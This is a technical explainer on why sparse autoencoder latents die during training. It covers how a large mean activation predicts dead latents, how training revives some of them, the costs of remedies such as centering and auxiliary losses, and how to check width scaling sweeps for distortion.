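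TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but their latents can die too. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents and no auxiliary loss on Llama-3.1 8B for about 400 million tokens. With *k* = 32, 88% of the latents were dead, compared with about 80% for *k* = 64 or 128. On Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents, the share was between 2% and 14%.

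Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead latents to strongly overlapping directions. On artificial data in which all directions shared a large common component, more than 96% of TopK latents died. If the coefficients in that data are positive, as they are in an SAE, the common component also gives the activations a large mean, which can kill latents by itself.

### How a large mean decides a latent's fate

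Simon and colleagues found that many latents are dead before training begins. At that point the SAE's biases are usually zero, so a latent with encoder direction *w* gives an activation *x* the score

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

where μ is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the input. If μ is large, a latent that points away from it has a negative score on every token and never activates. A latent that points strongly towards μ activates on everything. In a TopK SAE, the same few latents win on every token, and even latents with positive scores can fail to reach the top *k*.

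The severity of the problem depends on the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where σ is the list of standard deviations of the individual coordinates. For random encoder directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, the constant term varies between latents with a standard deviation of about $\lVert \mu \rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The input-dependent term varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about $\lVert \sigma \rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Over *N* tokens, its largest value is about *C* standard deviations, where *C* is 4.26 for *N* = 100,000. A latent is dead if even this value can't lift its score above zero. The dimension cancels out, and the share of latents with permanently negative scores is

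$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a TopK SAE, the score must also exceed those of most other latents. The share that never reaches the top *k* is approximately

$$P = \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

These formulas give the following shares for *k* = 64 and 8,192 latents:

| γ | Score always negative | Never in the top *k* |
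|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |

The TopK formula also implies that alive width at the start of training grows much more slowly than total width. With *k* = 32 and γ = 3, about 1,200 latents are alive in a dictionary of 16,384, about 2,500 in one of 131,072 and about 5,100 in one of 1,048,576. Each eightfold increase in width only about doubles the number of alive latents, although training can revive some of the dead ones.

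Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 model-layer combinations from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between γ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.89 for latents that never reached the top *k* and 0.82 for latents whose scores were always negative. The formulas have no fitted constants, so these correlations are strong evidence for the mechanism. On some layers the formula for negative scores predicts too many deaths, because occasional extreme activations keep alive latents that it counts as dead.

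### Why training revives some latents but not others

Training revives dead latents in two ways, at very different speeds. In one, latents outside the top *k* become active again when the activations of the selected latents shrink. This took about 200,000 steps on artificial data with γ = 20.

Latents with permanently negative scores recover only when the SAE's bias learns the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, none of these latents recovered. The bias learns slowly because the gradient of an encoder weight grows with the size of the input, while the gradient of the bias does not. Live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have trained the bias. With γ of 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. With γ of 30 or more, it had reached only 50–70% after 2 million steps (about 8 billion training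 vectors at their batch size of 4,096), and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

The ratio γ predicts how many latents start out dead, but not how long they take to recover. A layer of AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and a layer of ESM3, a protein language model, both had γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of their latents dead. After the same amount of training, the share was still 98% in AlphaFold3 but had fallen to 83% in ESM3. The mean activation was 160 times larger in AlphaFold3, so the bias had to change by much more.

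Subtracting the mean from the activations before training avoids the wait. At the start, this reduced the dead share from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It also changed how useful extra width appeared. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a good match among the latents of SAEs on ESM3:

| Width | Without centering | With centering |
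|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Quadrupling the width uncovered 12 more concepts without centering and 27 more with it. The narrowest centered SAE found more concepts than the widest uncentered one. A researcher who ran only the uncentered SAEs might conclude that width hardly matters.

The results for language models are more reassuring. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents on every language model in their suite, and centering made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia. But these models were small and the SAEs had only 8,192 latents, so a large mean could still be a cause of the dead latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, especially as Anthropic's April 2024 recipe starts both biases at zero instead of centering the activations.

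### Remedies and their costs

The main remedies take very different amounts of compute:

| Remedy | Extra compute | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Start the encoder as the decoder's transpose | None | Does not remove a large mean |
| Auxiliary loss | About 10% | Does not revive latents with permanently negative scores |
| Penalty on inactive latents, with biases set from data | Small in dense training | Anthropic gives no figures for its separate effect |
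| Resampling | Occasional searches for badly reconstructed activations | Disrupts training |
| Centering | Almost none | Not enough if a few directions carry nearly all the variance |

Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder makes each latent respond to the direction it adds to the reconstruction, so its first activations are more likely to reduce the error. Anthropic's 2024 recipe and OpenAI's both include this step. It takes no extra compute, so there is little reason to leave it out.

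OpenAI's auxiliary loss uses enough compute to train about 10% more latents, so it is worth using if it raises alive width by more than that. Simon and colleagues found that it worked well at moderate γ but much less well when γ was 30 or more. It helped mainly by preventing more latents from dying. As the winning latents shrink, some active latents fall below zero, and the auxiliary loss keeps many of them alive. It did not make the bias learn faster.

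In January 2025, Anthropic described a penalty that applies whenever a latent's score is below its activation threshold, which provides a gradient even on tokens where the latent is inactive. Because latents are inactive almost all the time, the penalty's weight has to be tiny (0.000003). The recipe also uses a sample of data to set each latent's starting bias so that the latent activates on 10,000/*n* of tokens, where *n* is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents are therefore active on each token at the start, whatever the width, and the sparsity penalty reduces this number throughout training. Anthropic called the penalty on inactive latents "extremely helpful" and thought the starting biases were important too.

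Resampling can make agreement between seeds jump temporarily, which complicates decisions about when to stop training. Anthropic's April 2024 update found that neither resampling nor ghost gradients, an artificial training signal for dead latents, improved loss once fewer than 1% of latents were dead. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that ghost gradients helped greatly on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. A remedy that works on a small model therefore needs to be retested on the model of interest.

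The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, is the best center to subtract. A few extremely large activations can pull the ordinary mean far from a typical activation. On one layer of ModernBERT, a language model, subtracting the mean raised the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 55% to 89%, while subtracting the geometric median lowered it to zero. Simon and colleagues needed only 500 tokens to calculate the median.

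Centering failed on Evo1, a DNA model in which 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance. About 58% of latents were still dead after training because the latents aligned with those few directions kept activating in place of the others. Rescaling the activations to give every direction the same variance removed the dead latents at the start, but it also changes how much weight the SAE's loss gives to different errors.

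A higher alive width doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. Chaudhry and colleagues designed an SAE with an additional penalty on squared activations and an L1 penalty that adapts to each latent. On Llama-3.1 8B, it had far more live latents than their TopK SAE but reconstructed much less well:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Alive width | EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | about 16,000 | 0.505 |
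| Adaptive penalty | 34.5 | about 58,000 | 0.199 |

Alive width is therefore useful for correcting a sweep that uses one method throughout, but not for predicting which of two methods will have the lower loss.

### How the alive share depends on data

Some latents may be dead because the SAE has not seen enough data. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) trained TopK SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecasting model. GraphCast represents the atmosphere as a grid of points, and each training example was the activation vector of one point at one time. The SAEs had 2,048 to 16,384 latents, with 16 to 256 active at a time. All were trained with the auxiliary loss and without repeating any data.

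MacMillan and Ouellette measured how much data each SAE needed before 90% of its latents were alive. This amount approximately followed a power law, with an offset that depended on width. SAEs with a low *k* took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially when they were wide, and some never reached 90%. This fits the learning-events argument, since the average latent activates less often when *k* is low or the SAE is wide.

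In the sparsest SAEs, width had no measurable effect on the loss. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest this could be because these SAEs never revived their dead latents. A sweep over such runs would make width appear to have almost no value, when the real problem might be too little training or a poor method for reviving dead latents.

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with very little data. They trained SAEs on an image generator's gradients, rather than its activations, to find directions that change how it draws a given concept. For the concept "monster", every SAE used the same 50,000 vectors and *k* = 32. A latent counted as active if at least one vector activated it.

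| Width | Active latents | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

The number of active latents grew as about $n^{0.52}$, more slowly than in the Sonnet SAEs. A shortage of data is a likely reason, since the widest SAE had more latents than training vectors. But Skierś and colleagues did not repeat the test with more vectors, so it's unclear whether the cause was a lack of data or a failure of training. They chose the narrowest dictionary, which makes sense for a fixed set of 50,000 vectors but is weak evidence about the best width with more data.

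Neither study varied the number of unique vectors while holding the number of training steps fixed, so their results don't separate the effect of new data on reviving latents from the effect of additional steps on the same data. This matters for replay, which adds steps but no new examples.

### Checking a sweep for dead latents

A researcher can check whether dead latents have changed the recommended split without training any new SAEs:

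1. For every run, report alive width as well as total width, using the same window throughout. For the widest SAEs, count again with a window ten times longer.
2. Plot alive width against total width on logarithmic axes, separately for each number of training tokens. A slope close to 1, at the same height for every training length, means that no correction is needed.
3. Fit the loss again with alive width in place of total width, and fit alive width itself as a function of *n* and *T*. Keep total width in the formula for compute, because dead latents still use it.
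4. Flag every run with more than about 10% dead latents, and repeat the original fit without those runs.
5. Compare the best widths from the three fits at the budget of the planned run.

The 10% threshold is a rule of thumb. If 10% of latents are dead and *a* = 0.48, the loss from limited width rises by about 5%. In the Llama example with a budget of 20.5 trillion, this would lower EV by about 0.002, which is less than the fitted law's typical error.

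Dropping the flagged runs can introduce a new bias. They will often be short runs of wide SAEs, which matter most for locating the frontier. Without them, the fit has to extrapolate to wide SAEs with short training. If the three fits differ by less than about 40% in width, the difference is unimportant because the frontier has a flat peak. If they differ by more, it is better to retrain a few of the flagged SAEs with centering or an auxiliary loss. If their loss falls substantially, the researcher should rerun the rest of the sweep with the same remedy and use it in the final run too.
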